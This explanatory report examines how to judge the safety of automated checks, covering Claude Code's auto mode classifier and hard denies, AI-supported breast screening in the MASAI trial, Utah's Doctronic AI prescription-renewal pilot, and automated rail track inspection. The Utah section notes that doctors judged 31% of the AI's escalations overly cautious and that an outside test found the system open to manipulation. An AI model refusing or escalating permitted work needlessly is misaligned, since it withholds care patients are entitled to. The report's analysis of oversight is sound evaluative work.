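Anthropic has never recommended auto mode for everything. In March it wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves each action by hand, and that the mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In its August article, Anthropic reported favourable numbers for auto mode but still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

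Some customers check high-stakes actions themselves. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll software company, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode whenever a session touches production systems and verifies each command by hand, because he weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be. Engineers at Nuro and at Garner Health, a healthcare company, also take back control before the agent communicates with other people on their behalf. These users review a few actions a day instead of hundreds, which is probably the only way to keep a human reviewer attentive.

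Anthropic has also set fixed rules for a few of the worst cases. In August it described "hard denies", chiefly sending code or secrets outside the organisation, which the classifier is never supposed to approve, even at the user's request. In auto mode, Claude Code also asks for confirmation before it runs a command that it recognises as deleting critical parts of the file system. These rules don't improve the average miss rate, but they guard against some of the irreversible losses.

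Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported that auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August. Enterprise accounts and developers who pay through the API still started with manual approval in September. According to the current version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is now the default for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on the individual and team plans, but noted that the August data apply only to Claude Code. Users who want a person to approve changes to a production system now have to switch auto mode off, or write a rule that forces a prompt, before the agent starts work.

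## Breast cancer screening with one radiologist and an AI

Nobody has published how many Claude Code sessions end in serious damage, so we can't tell from the evidence on auto mode whether severe failures became rarer. Breast cancer screening offers better evidence. Programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts) every two or three years, and researchers can follow those women afterwards to see whose cancer the screening missed. A Swedish trial followed more than 100,000 women to compare the usual reading by two radiologists with a system in which an AI selects which mammograms only one radiologist reads.

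### Double reading, recall and interval cancers

In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe the German process in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. If either radiologist finds a scan suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound or extra X-ray views. Only about 15% of the recalled women in the German study had cancer. European programmes generally aim to recall 3–7% of women, while American practices recall 10–12%, according to Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

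A false alarm in screening is a recall that finds no cancer. Misses are harder to count because nobody knows about them on the day. Programmes therefore track interval cancers, which are the system's severe misses. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next screening (or within two years of a woman's last one).

Not every interval cancer results from a reading error. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) reviewed the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and sorted them into false negatives, scans with minimal signs, and true negatives, where a careful second look found nothing to report. The interval cancer count also leaves out slow-growing cancers that radiologists miss at one screening and catch at the next. But a randomised trial should have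 about the same number of undetectable cancers in each group, so a clear difference in interval cancers between the groups would have to come from the reading.

### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in the Swedish screening programme to AI-supported or standard reading. After 19 exclusions, 53,043 women remained in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard group.

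In the AI group, a commercial system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Lund University, which helped run the trial, says the AI also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists. The number of readings fell by 44%, which implies that nearly nine women in ten had one reading instead of two.

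*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the trial's interim and full results. The interim analysis, of the first 80,033 women, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), so the researchers concluded only that detection had not fallen. In the full trial, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). The AI group had 76 more cancers detected and 83 more recalls than the standard group, so detection rose with almost no increase in false alarms.

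An AI could raise the detection rate and still cause more severe misses, if it found many small, slow-growing cancers but missed more of the fast-growing ones. The trial's final paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), tested for this by comparing the interval cancers in the two groups.

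| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% interval) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers (stage T2 or higher) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types (non-luminal A) | 43 | 59 |
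| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no worse, within a margin of 20%, which meant the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two interval-cancer rates had to stay below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading narrowly met that standard. The data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. For every 100,000 women screened in a year, the best estimate is 21 fewer interval cancers, and the upper limit is 32 more.

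AusDoc's headline therefore goes further than the trial. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026) correctly describes the 12% reduction as nonsignificant. Whether 20% was the right margin is a matter of judgement. That margin means accepting up to 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women to save nearly half of the radiologists' reading time.

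The large and aggressive interval cancers matter most for the tail, and all of those counts were lower with AI. They are also small. For two counts $a$ and $b$ in groups of nearly equal size, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio is

$$\frac{a}{b}\times \exp\!\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac1a+\frac1b}\right).$$

With 82 and 93, this gives roughly the published interval. With 38 and 48, the numbers of large interval cancers, it gives 0.52 to 1.21. So the large cancers taken alone would narrowly fail the 20% test, even though there were a fifth fewer of them with AI-supported reading. Gommers and colleagues report these subgroups only descriptively.

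The gain in sensitivity, which here means the share of all known cancers that screening found, exaggerates the reduction in missed cancers. The miss rate fell by about a quarter, from 26.2% to 19.5%, while the number of interval cancers fell by about an eighth. The miss rate fell more because finding more cancers also raises the total. Screening found 338 of 420 known cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the standard group. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening but prevented only about 11 interval cancers. Leaving chance aside, the other 65 would have come to light more than two years later, or never. Some of those women probably benefited from earlier treatment, while others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The rate of interval cancers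 per 1,000 women is the better measure of severe misses, because finding additional harmless cancers does not change it.

Even with these limits, MASAI directly tests whether the AI raises the risk of severe failures for individual patients. The worked example at the start used invented severe miss rates for both people and the AI. MASAI measured severe misses in real patients and used radiologists' ordinary work as its baseline. This was possible because severe misses in screening are common enough to count, with 175 among 105,915 women. If the AI had made them much more likely, the trial would probably have shown it.

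### Evidence from other programmes

MASAI is the only one of the main studies that randomised women. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research published up to 2025, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) rate the certainty of MASAI's evidence as moderate and use it as the main reference point for the other evidence. They note that the other studies' larger and more precise gains in detection came mostly from non-randomised designs, as one would expect if something other than the AI explained part of the gains.

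ScreenTrustCAD, also in Sweden, was a prospective trial with a paired design, in which the radiologists and the AI all read the same mammograms. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, according to Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging. The paired design removes any difference between groups of women, but it makes interval cancers much less informative. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a high AI score sent a scan to the consensus conference even if both radiologists had cleared it. All three readers therefore checked every woman's scan, and nobody can tell which cancers would have been missed with only two.

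PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, was observational. Two radiologists read every scan, so the study did not test replacing one of them with AI. Each radiologist chose for each scan whether to use viewing software with AI support. The AI labelled some scans as normal and raised an alert if a radiologist judged a scan normal that it had rated highly suspicious. Among 461,818 women, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, after adjustment for which radiologists read the scans and how the AI had rated them. The unadjusted rates were much closer, at 6.4 and 6.0, so the result depends heavily on that adjustment. More than half of the increase came from cancers that had not yet spread beyond the milk ducts. The increase in invasive cancers was 7.8%, which could easily be due to chance. PRAIM therefore gives little information about severe misses.

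Since November 2021, the Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, has had one radiologist instead of two read low-risk scans alongside the AI. Two radiologists still read the rest, with AI assistance. In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared women screened before and after the switch and found that reading work fell by 33.5%. The cancer detection rate rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, but other changes between the two periods may also have contributed, such as longer gaps between screenings, which give cancers more time to grow.

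Lauritzen also examined interval cancers in a larger before-and-after comparison of 270,974 women. Their share of all cancers fell from 30.3% to 26.7%, but the detection rate rose from 6.5 to 7.8 per 1,000. Together these figures imply about 2.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women both before and after. The share fell because screening found more cancers, while a woman's chance of having an interval cancer hardly changed. This supports MASAI's finding that severe misses did not rise, but it does not suggest that they fell.

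A radiologist and an AI can match two radiologists partly because they miss different cancers. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* tested an AI on 249,402 past screenings from southern Denmark, with its threshold set to match the specificity of the radiologists who had read the scans first. The AI flagged almost as many cancers in total as the first readers (1,273 against 1,291), but it flagged fewer of the cancers that screening had found (1,156 against 1,252) and more of the later interval cancers (117 against 39).

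The AI used in Copenhagen also has a known weakness in detecting changes since a woman's previous mammogram. Vejborg (2026), in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region*, reports on the first 13 months of the programme, which she heads. The AI rated 53,438 of 79,270 scans as low-risk. Radiologists recalled 215 of the women with low-risk scans and found 14 cancers, all of which were new or had changed since the previous mammogram. Unlike the radiologists, the AI did not compare scans with earlier ones.

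### Faults that affect a whole programme

MASAI averaged results over 53,043 women in the AI group, but all of them depended on the same AI system. A fault in that system could affect every woman at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Each woman's screening is a separate test of how well the AI reads a mammogram, but not of whether the system will fail as a whole.

The trial provides little information about the rate of programme-wide faults, because recruitment lasted only about 20 months, or 1.65 years. Even if no such fault occurred in that time, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/1.65, or about 1.8 faults a year. Recruiting ten times as many women over the same 20 months would not have lowered that bound.

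A fault could come from a software update that shifts the risk scores, a new scanner whose images differ from those the AI learned from, or a wrong setting. In May 2022 the Danish programme changed one such setting, raising the score below which a scan counts as low-risk. Its recall rate with AI was 2.72% before the change and 2.29% after it, according to Vejborg. That change was deliberate, but an accidental one would have applied to just as many women. The simulations that persuaded the programme to adopt the AI used version 1.7.0 of the software, and by February 2026 the programme was running version 2.1.0-B.

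Accuracy also varies widely from place to place. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled 14 studies of AI reading mammograms on its own. They measured the probability that the AI scores a randomly chosen scan with cancer above one without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.89, but they expect the figure in a new setting to fall between 0.73 and 0.96. They conclude that each programme needs to validate the AI on its own scans before using it.

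The remaining radiologist limits the harm an AI fault can do. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year and a fault gives every scan a low score for a year, leaving one radiologist to read each scan with no useful help. The first readers in southern Denmark caught about 85% of the cancers that double reading found. At that rate, and with the 5.0 cancers per 1,000 that MASAI's standard group had, the programme would find about 424 cancers instead of 500. At most 76 more women would have an interval cancer, since some of the missed cancers would not be found until the next screening. By MASAI's best estimate, the AI prevents 21 interval cancers in a normal year. If one year in ten went wrong like this, the AI would prevent about 190 interval cancers in the nine good years and cause up to 76 in the bad one, so it would still improve the average but make the worst year much worse.

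This estimate assumes that a radiologist still reads the scans, and does so as carefully as before, although a reassuring score may affect a clinician's judgment. Eisemann and colleagues modelled a version of PRAIM in which nobody reads the 57% of scans that the AI labels normal. Cancer detection stayed 16.7% above the control group's, and the recall rate fell by 15%. Those averages look excellent, but if the AI started to label cancers as normal, no radiologist would be reading those scans to limit the harm.

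### The English invitation failure

Programme-wide screening errors have happened without AI. On 2 May 2018, the British Health Secretary told Parliament that an estimated 450,000 women in England had not been invited to their final breast screening since 2009. Cancer Research UK's *450000 women missed out on breast screening appointments due to computer error* (2018) reported that, by the best estimate at the time, this had shortened 135 to 270 lives. Officials blamed an algorithm that selected women for a trial of screening at older ages.

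That December, the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) concluded instead that the computer systems had broadly worked as intended. They selected women by year of birth, so a woman's last invitation came in the year she turned 68, 69 or 70. In November 2013 officials issued a new specification that promised women screening every 36 months "until they reach the age of 71". No one checked whether the computers could deliver this or told the screening units that anything had changed, and none of the organisations involved could later explain how the specification had been approved.

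The count of affected women fell as officials examined the data. The original 450,000 included women who had died or moved away. The figure dropped to about 196,000, the number of women the programme contacted, and then to about 122,000. The review concluded that about 117,000 of these had received their last invitation when the system was meant to send it. Only around 5,000 had missed one, mainly because staff made mistakes with two computer systems that were hard to use or because screening rounds ran late. Public Health England's *Internal PHE investigation into the national breast screening incident of 2018* (2018) still counted over 120,000, because it measured the programme against the 2013 specification. Both accounts attribute the incident mainly to the mismatch between that specification and the computer systems.

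The failure was therefore far smaller than ministers first announced. The programme screens about 2 million women a year, so 5,000 missed invitations over nine years were about 0.03% of screenings. Much of the harm came from the announcement itself. The review estimated that 129,000 women were wrongly warned that they might have missed a screening.

The case still shows how a programme-wide error can go unnoticed. The mismatch lasted more than four years. The official performance indicators covered women "50–70" without saying whether that included women who were already 70, and too few women were affected to noticeably change the annual totals. A software supplier had questioned part of the age calculation in 2009, and a screening unit in the West Midlands noticed in March 2017 that the system was ignoring women's month of birth. Both were told that the software was working as specified.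 Officials found the pattern only because a new computer system, introduced in 2016, let them see the ages of invited women across the whole country. A trial of radiologists or AI would not have found the problem, because women who weren't invited had no mammograms to read.

### Monitoring after deployment

European guidance now accepts AI in place of some second readings, provided that programmes keep checking the results. In August 2025 the European Society of Breast Imaging called rigorous surveillance after deployment "mandatory" for any use of AI in screening. In the society's recommendations, Schiaffino and colleagues tell programmes to monitor outcomes such as recall, biopsy and cancer detection rates. They also allow radiologists to overrule the AI without giving a reason. Bertolaccini and colleagues reported in July 2026 that a national guideline panel in Italy suggests using AI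 to decide whether each mammogram goes to one or two human readers.

Monitoring these rates would catch a crude fault quickly. A programme screening 100,000 women a year at MASAI's detection rate would find about 53 cancers a month. If the AI stopped contributing anything, that would drop to about 35, which would be noticeable within a month or two.

A subtle fault is much harder to detect. Suppose an update causes screening to miss one in twenty of the cancers it would otherwise find, perhaps all of a single type. This 5% fall reaches two standard deviations only when the expected number of cancers, $N$, satisfies $0.05N = 2\sqrt{N}$. That gives $N = 1{,}600$, or two and a half years of screening. The recall rate would not help. Only about three in ten recalled women have cancer, so recalls would fall by just 1.5%, less than they vary by chance from one year to the next.

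Interval cancers are the most direct evidence of severe misses, but they take up to two years to appear. Denmark reports them as a national quality indicator, separately for the first and second years after screening, which gives an early figure after 12 months. A programme could find some faults sooner by running each new software version on an archive of past mammograms with known outcomes. If an update made the AI miss one type of cancer, this test would reveal the fault before the update reached any patient, but it would not show how the AI handles images from a new scanner.

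## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

Utah is testing an AI that decides whether to renew prescriptions, in a pilot with no comparison group. Since January 2026, people in the state have been able to renew existing prescriptions through Doctronic, a company that runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. A renewal costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Serious harm from a repeat prescription is probably much rarer than severe misses in breast screening, which are common enough for a large trial to count.

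When the system launched, a doctor reviewed every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, although Fortune (2026) reported at the time that the system needed no doctor. Doctors were still reviewing every renewal seven months later. The plan is to withdraw them in stages.

### How a renewal works

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the process. Despite its title, it is the final text, which all parties signed in October 2025.

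A patient creates an account, proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks them against Surescripts, a national prescription database. It then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, what side effects the patient has noticed, what else they take, whether they have had any new illnesses, and whether they have had the necessary blood tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, or if the records conflict, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of the company's doctors.

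The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose. The agreement lists 192 drugs the AI may renew, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The list leaves out controlled substances (drugs with a legally recognised risk of abuse), but it includes several blood thinners, which can cause fatal bleeding.

### What Utah waived

Utah law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. For the length of the pilot, the state's licensing division agreed not to take action against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals, or against the doctors whose names appear on them. It also waived the usual requirement that a telehealth provider keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. The state can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

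Patients can still sue, but Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Under that cap, the company would bear almost none of the cost of a rare disaster. In May 2026 the state's AI office proposed to remove the malpractice disclaimer and lift the cap for renewals.

Utah can't waive federal law. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought permission from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software.

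### The three phases

In the first phase, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends renewals directly and a doctor reviews each one afterwards. In the third, doctors review a sample of 5–10% each month.

Accounts differ on when the first phase ends. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, but the signed agreement set the first phase at 250 patients in total and the second at the next 1,000. The state later changed the first threshold, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and only with the office's approval. Doctronic may have intended this from the start.

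The change makes the first phase much more informative about dangerous drugs. Five of the 192 drugs on the original list belong to the class that prevents blood clots. If patients had requested every drug equally often, only six or seven of the first 250 patients would have been taking one of those five drugs. Even if all of their renewals had been successful, the failure rate for the class could still have been more than a third. Under the new rule, doctors would review 250 renewals for that class alone, if the state's groups match the classes on the list.

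Sources also disagree about how many cases will be reviewed in the second phase. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check only 10% of them, but under the signed agreement, doctors review all of them. If doctors reviewed only a tenth of the next 1,000 cases, the two phases would total 350 reviews instead of 1,250.

### What the results measure

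In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. News reports put the doctors' agreement with those recommendations at either 91% or 97%, and both figures are correct.

The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9% of cases, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor reviewed those cases and usually agreed with the AI. Overall, 97% of recommended renewals were considered appropriate by at least one of the two doctors.

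This procedure can only raise the agreement rate, because no second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first had agreed. If both doctors had to approve, the rate could not be higher than 91%. Doctronic's agreement with Utah lists what to measure but sets no pass mark. The state's newer agreements for AI systems that diagnose and treat patients require at least 95% agreement before doctors stop reviewing each case in advance. Doctronic would pass that test only on the second figure.

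Neither figure is a miss rate, but the published percentages allow a rough calculation of how often the AI recommended a renewal that a doctor would have held back. For every 1,000 requests that reached a decision, they imply the following, using the first doctor's judgement:

| | Doctor would renew | Doctor would hold back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalated to a doctor | 87 | 193 | 280 |
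| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The AI therefore let through 65 of the 258 requests the doctor would have held back, or 25%. If we count only the recommended renewals that both doctors questioned, about 22 in every 1,000 requests, the rate falls to 10%. The AI also held back about 12% of the requests the doctor would have renewed. Most of these 65 requests would probably have done no harm, since a doctor who wants a blood test usually expects a normal result. But an AI can agree with doctors on more than 90% of its recommendations and still let through a quarter of the requests they would have held back.

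All these figures come from Doctronic's own doctors, and neither article gives the number of cases. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained data that the company had reported to the state, and published them with the radio station KUER in October. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of the data, the system received 2,317 requests from January to September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600. If the AI had recommended renewal for 72% of all requests, it would have done so about 1,670 times. Many people probably dropped out before the AI reached a decision, for instance because their drug wasn't on the list.

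In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. If doctors reviewed about 600 renewals, that is roughly 2%, which fits the 3% implied by the earlier results. The company says no patient has suffered harm.

The new threshold seems to have slowed the pilot considerably. With fewer than 600 completed renewals, at most two groups of medicines can have reached 250. In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). But in about August, co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were still reviewing everything. The agreement's first term ended in October, and any extension required a new decision by the state.

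Utah's pilot began without plans for an independent evaluation, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state has since begun one, using ten volunteer clinicians. An outside security test found that the system may be vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, but the state judged that existing safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

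### The medical board's objection and the state's answer

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state in a letter to suspend it immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because someone has to judge whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or new drug interactions have appeared, and whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, patients may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

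The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so patients were already receiving the normal standard of care. That is a good answer for the first phase, but the board was objecting to renewals without a doctor's assessment, and the pilot is meant to find out whether the state can allow them.

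The state made a stronger case in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), published on 6 May. The office was considering whether to require the AI to consult each patient's medical record, which can include test results and doctors' notes that Surescripts lacks. It decided against a strict requirement and instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and note the reason if they refused.

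Its main argument is that requiring full medical records would hold the AI to a standard that much of the existing system doesn't meet. Doctors often renew prescriptions from a queue, with little attention to recent tests. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients they have never met. In most states, including Utah, pharmacists can provide an emergency refill based only on their own records.

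The office admits that the comparison is imperfect. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Doctronic's system also handles long-term treatment, where a patient's history matters most. The memorandum doesn't estimate how often doctors renew a prescription they should have stopped. If doctors rarely look at test results, the AI could easily do better than they do, but nobody has measured either.

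The second argument is that missing medication is dangerous. The office cites an estimate that links failure to take prescribed medicine with 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Only some of those deaths are related to renewals. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, a share that includes people who can't afford the drug. Even if all of that 30% were preventable, that would be 37,500 deaths a year nationwide, or about 375 in Utah, which has roughly 1% of the population.

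Even a small benefit could outweigh a rare harm. If the AI's mistakes seriously injured one patient per 10,000 renewals, preventing one equally serious injury per 10,000 would offset that harm. That is quite plausible for people who would otherwise run out of blood pressure tablets, and less so for people who would have asked their own doctor. About three months into the pilot, the state acknowledged in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

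The third argument is that the state can keep the most dangerous drugs off the list. According to the memorandum, the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so medical records would add little. This is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. The memorandum itself includes kidney tests for metformin and thyroid tests among the useful information a medical record might provide.

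### Removing the drugs that can kill

The office also proposed tighter rules for particular drugs. It recommended removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause fatal ones. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache pills, leaving 190 drugs on the list.

Excluding a drug like flecainide from AI renewals hardly changes the number of mistakes but can greatly reduce the number of deaths. In an invented example, an AI handles 100,000 renewals a year, 500 of them for a dangerous drug, and wrongly approves 2% of renewals for every drug. A wrong approval kills one in 50 patients on the dangerous drug and one in 10,000 on the others. Excluding the dangerous drug would prevent only 10 of the AI's 2,000 wrong approvals, but about half of the deaths expected from them.

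| | Wrong approvals a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drug | 10 | 0.2 |
| All other drugs | 1,990 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2,000 | 0.4 |

Taking the dangerous drug off the list prevents only 10 of the 2,000 wrong approvals but halves the expected deaths. The AI is no more accurate than before, but its mistakes are less severe on average because it no longer handles the cases in which a mistake is most likely to kill. We can tell that removing the drug helps without knowing the AI's exact miss rate.

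For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the office proposed extra screening instead of removing them. Before each renewal, the AI would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine or stool, signs of bleeding in the brain, newly started painkillers such as aspirin, and recent or planned surgery. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor at about 90 days and twice a year after that, with current laboratory results on file.

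These questions would catch some of the mistakes most likely to end in a fatal bleed, but they would barely affect the overall miss rate, since only a few of the drugs on the list are blood thinners. The short first supply and the required visits would also limit how long any mistake could last. The state has confirmed the removal of the two drugs, but its published list of changes to the contract doesn't include the screening questions.

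Both measures can also harm patients. A patient on flecainide still needs the drug, and if they can't reach a doctor in time, the removal only replaces one danger with another. The same is true of blood thinners, because a patient who stops taking one may have a stroke. A false alarm that delays the next supply could therefore do as much harm as a missed problem.

Excluding drugs also protects patients only from dangers that somebody has recognised. Clinical experts reviewed the list before the launch and removed several drugs, but left flecainide on it. The state proposed removing flecainide only after members of the medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticised the list.

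### What clean reviews can establish

If doctors find no serious errors in 250 renewals, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/250, or 1.2%, on the rate of serious errors. Finding no serious errors in 1,250 renewals by the end of the second phase would lower the bound to 0.24%. The first 250 are enough to rule out a very bad system, because if 2% of its decisions were serious errors, the chance of finding none in 250 would be less than 1%.

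A serious harm rate of one patient in 10,000 is far below either bound. A system with that rate has a 97.5% chance of getting through the first 250 renewals without a serious error and an 88% chance of getting through all 1,250, so the two phases probably wouldn't distinguish it from a perfectly safe system. If Utahns eventually used it to renew 100,000 prescriptions a year, it would seriously harm about ten people a year.

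Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would require 30,000 clean reviews. In the third phase, when doctors review at most a tenth of renewals, reaching that number would take at least 300,000 renewals. At the pilot's present rate of fewer than 800 renewals a year, this would take more than 370 years. Expanding to other states, which Doctronic hopes to do, would provide the evidence sooner but would also expose more patients to the risk. If one in 10,000 renewals caused serious harm, about 30 people would be harmed over 300,000 renewals, about 27 of them through renewals that doctors didn't review.

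Sampling is much better at finding a sudden fault that affects many patients. If an update caused the AI to overlook a common drug interaction and made 1% of renewals unsafe, a 10% sample of 100,000 renewals a year would include about eight unsafe ones each month. Doctors would probably notice the pattern within weeks, but by then the AI would have sent dozens of other unsafe renewals to pharmacies.

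These bounds are valid only if the reviewing doctors recognise every serious error. If they notice only half, the bounds double to 2.4% and 0.48%. During the pilot, the doctors have used the information that the AI gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If a patient forgets to mention failing kidneys, and neither the AI nor the doctor sees a blood test, both may approve the same dangerous renewal, and the case will count as agreement. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic, pointed out that rules can't escalate a case based on data that the system doesn't see. They also noted that public documents don't show that the AI can see test results or doctors' notes.

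The doctors' reviews also apply only to the version of the system they saw. They considered 31% of the AI's escalations overly cautious, and Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If the AI approved all of those cases, its approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%. The first 250 clean renewals would not have included any of these extra approvals, because the earlier version had escalated such requests as too risky.

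Detecting very rare harms requires finding out what happened to patients after their renewals. Doctronic must report any harm it learns of, and the agreement calls for a yearly review of clinical outcomes. But a patient who bleeds after a bad renewal will probably go to an emergency department, and the agreement doesn't require the hospital to tell Doctronic or the state.

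## Automated track inspection on American railways

On American railways, people and machines inspect the same track but mostly find different faults, whereas in Utah's pilot the AI and the doctors who review its renewals can miss the same problem. Since spring 2026, two of the largest freight railroads have halved how often inspectors examine some of their lines, in return for running automated inspection vehicles over those lines at least once a month.

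The automated check chiefly uses lasers and cameras to measure track geometry (the shape and position of the rails) and is not a general AI reviewer. But it raises the same question as the AI checks, and the Federal Railroad Administration (2025), which regulates railway safety, has answered that question in unusual detail. Its public letter of 5 December 2025 set numerical limits and reporting duties for any railroad that cuts back its visual inspections, and a trigger for reversing the cutback.

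### What the machines measure

Railroads mount the sensors on locomotives, special cars or ordinary-looking boxcars. Leffler reports in *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests as CSX Prepares July 2026* that the equipment can travel in regular freight trains at normal speed, which makes frequent checks cheap, and that it measures the track under the weight of a loaded train.

The regulator's limits cover six measurements. Gauge is the distance between the rails, alignment is how straight or evenly curved they run, and profile is how level each rail is along its length. Crosslevel is the difference in height between the two rails, and warp is how much that difference changes over a short distance. The sixth is the highest speed a curve's shape and banking allow.

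Federal rules divide track into classes, and the classes with higher speed limits have stricter geometry standards. In the letter, a geometry defect is a fault that requires trains to slow to the speed of a lower class. A serious defect, which the agency calls a "multiclass drop" defect, requires them to slow by two or more classes.

Many other faults can derail a train. In a 2023 letter quoted by Judge Smith (2024) in *BNSF Railway Company versus Federal Railroad Administration*, the agency said automated inspections can't directly detect poor drainage, vegetation, bad crossties, defective joint bars (the plates that join two lengths of rail), or faults in switches and crossings. The Association of American Railroads (2025), which represents the industry, agrees that people are best at inspecting vegetation, turnouts and frogs (the castings where one rail crosses another). Other instruments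 can detect some of the faults that geometry cars miss. Ultrasonic testing finds cracks inside rails that inspectors wouldn't detect either. Under the new rules, railroads may report data from ground-penetrating radar or camera systems, but those data don't count towards the limits.

The track workers' union, BMWED, says automated inspection can detect 26% of defects. Two Democratic members of Congress, Larsen and Titus (2025), say it can detect one type of defect but not 17 others.

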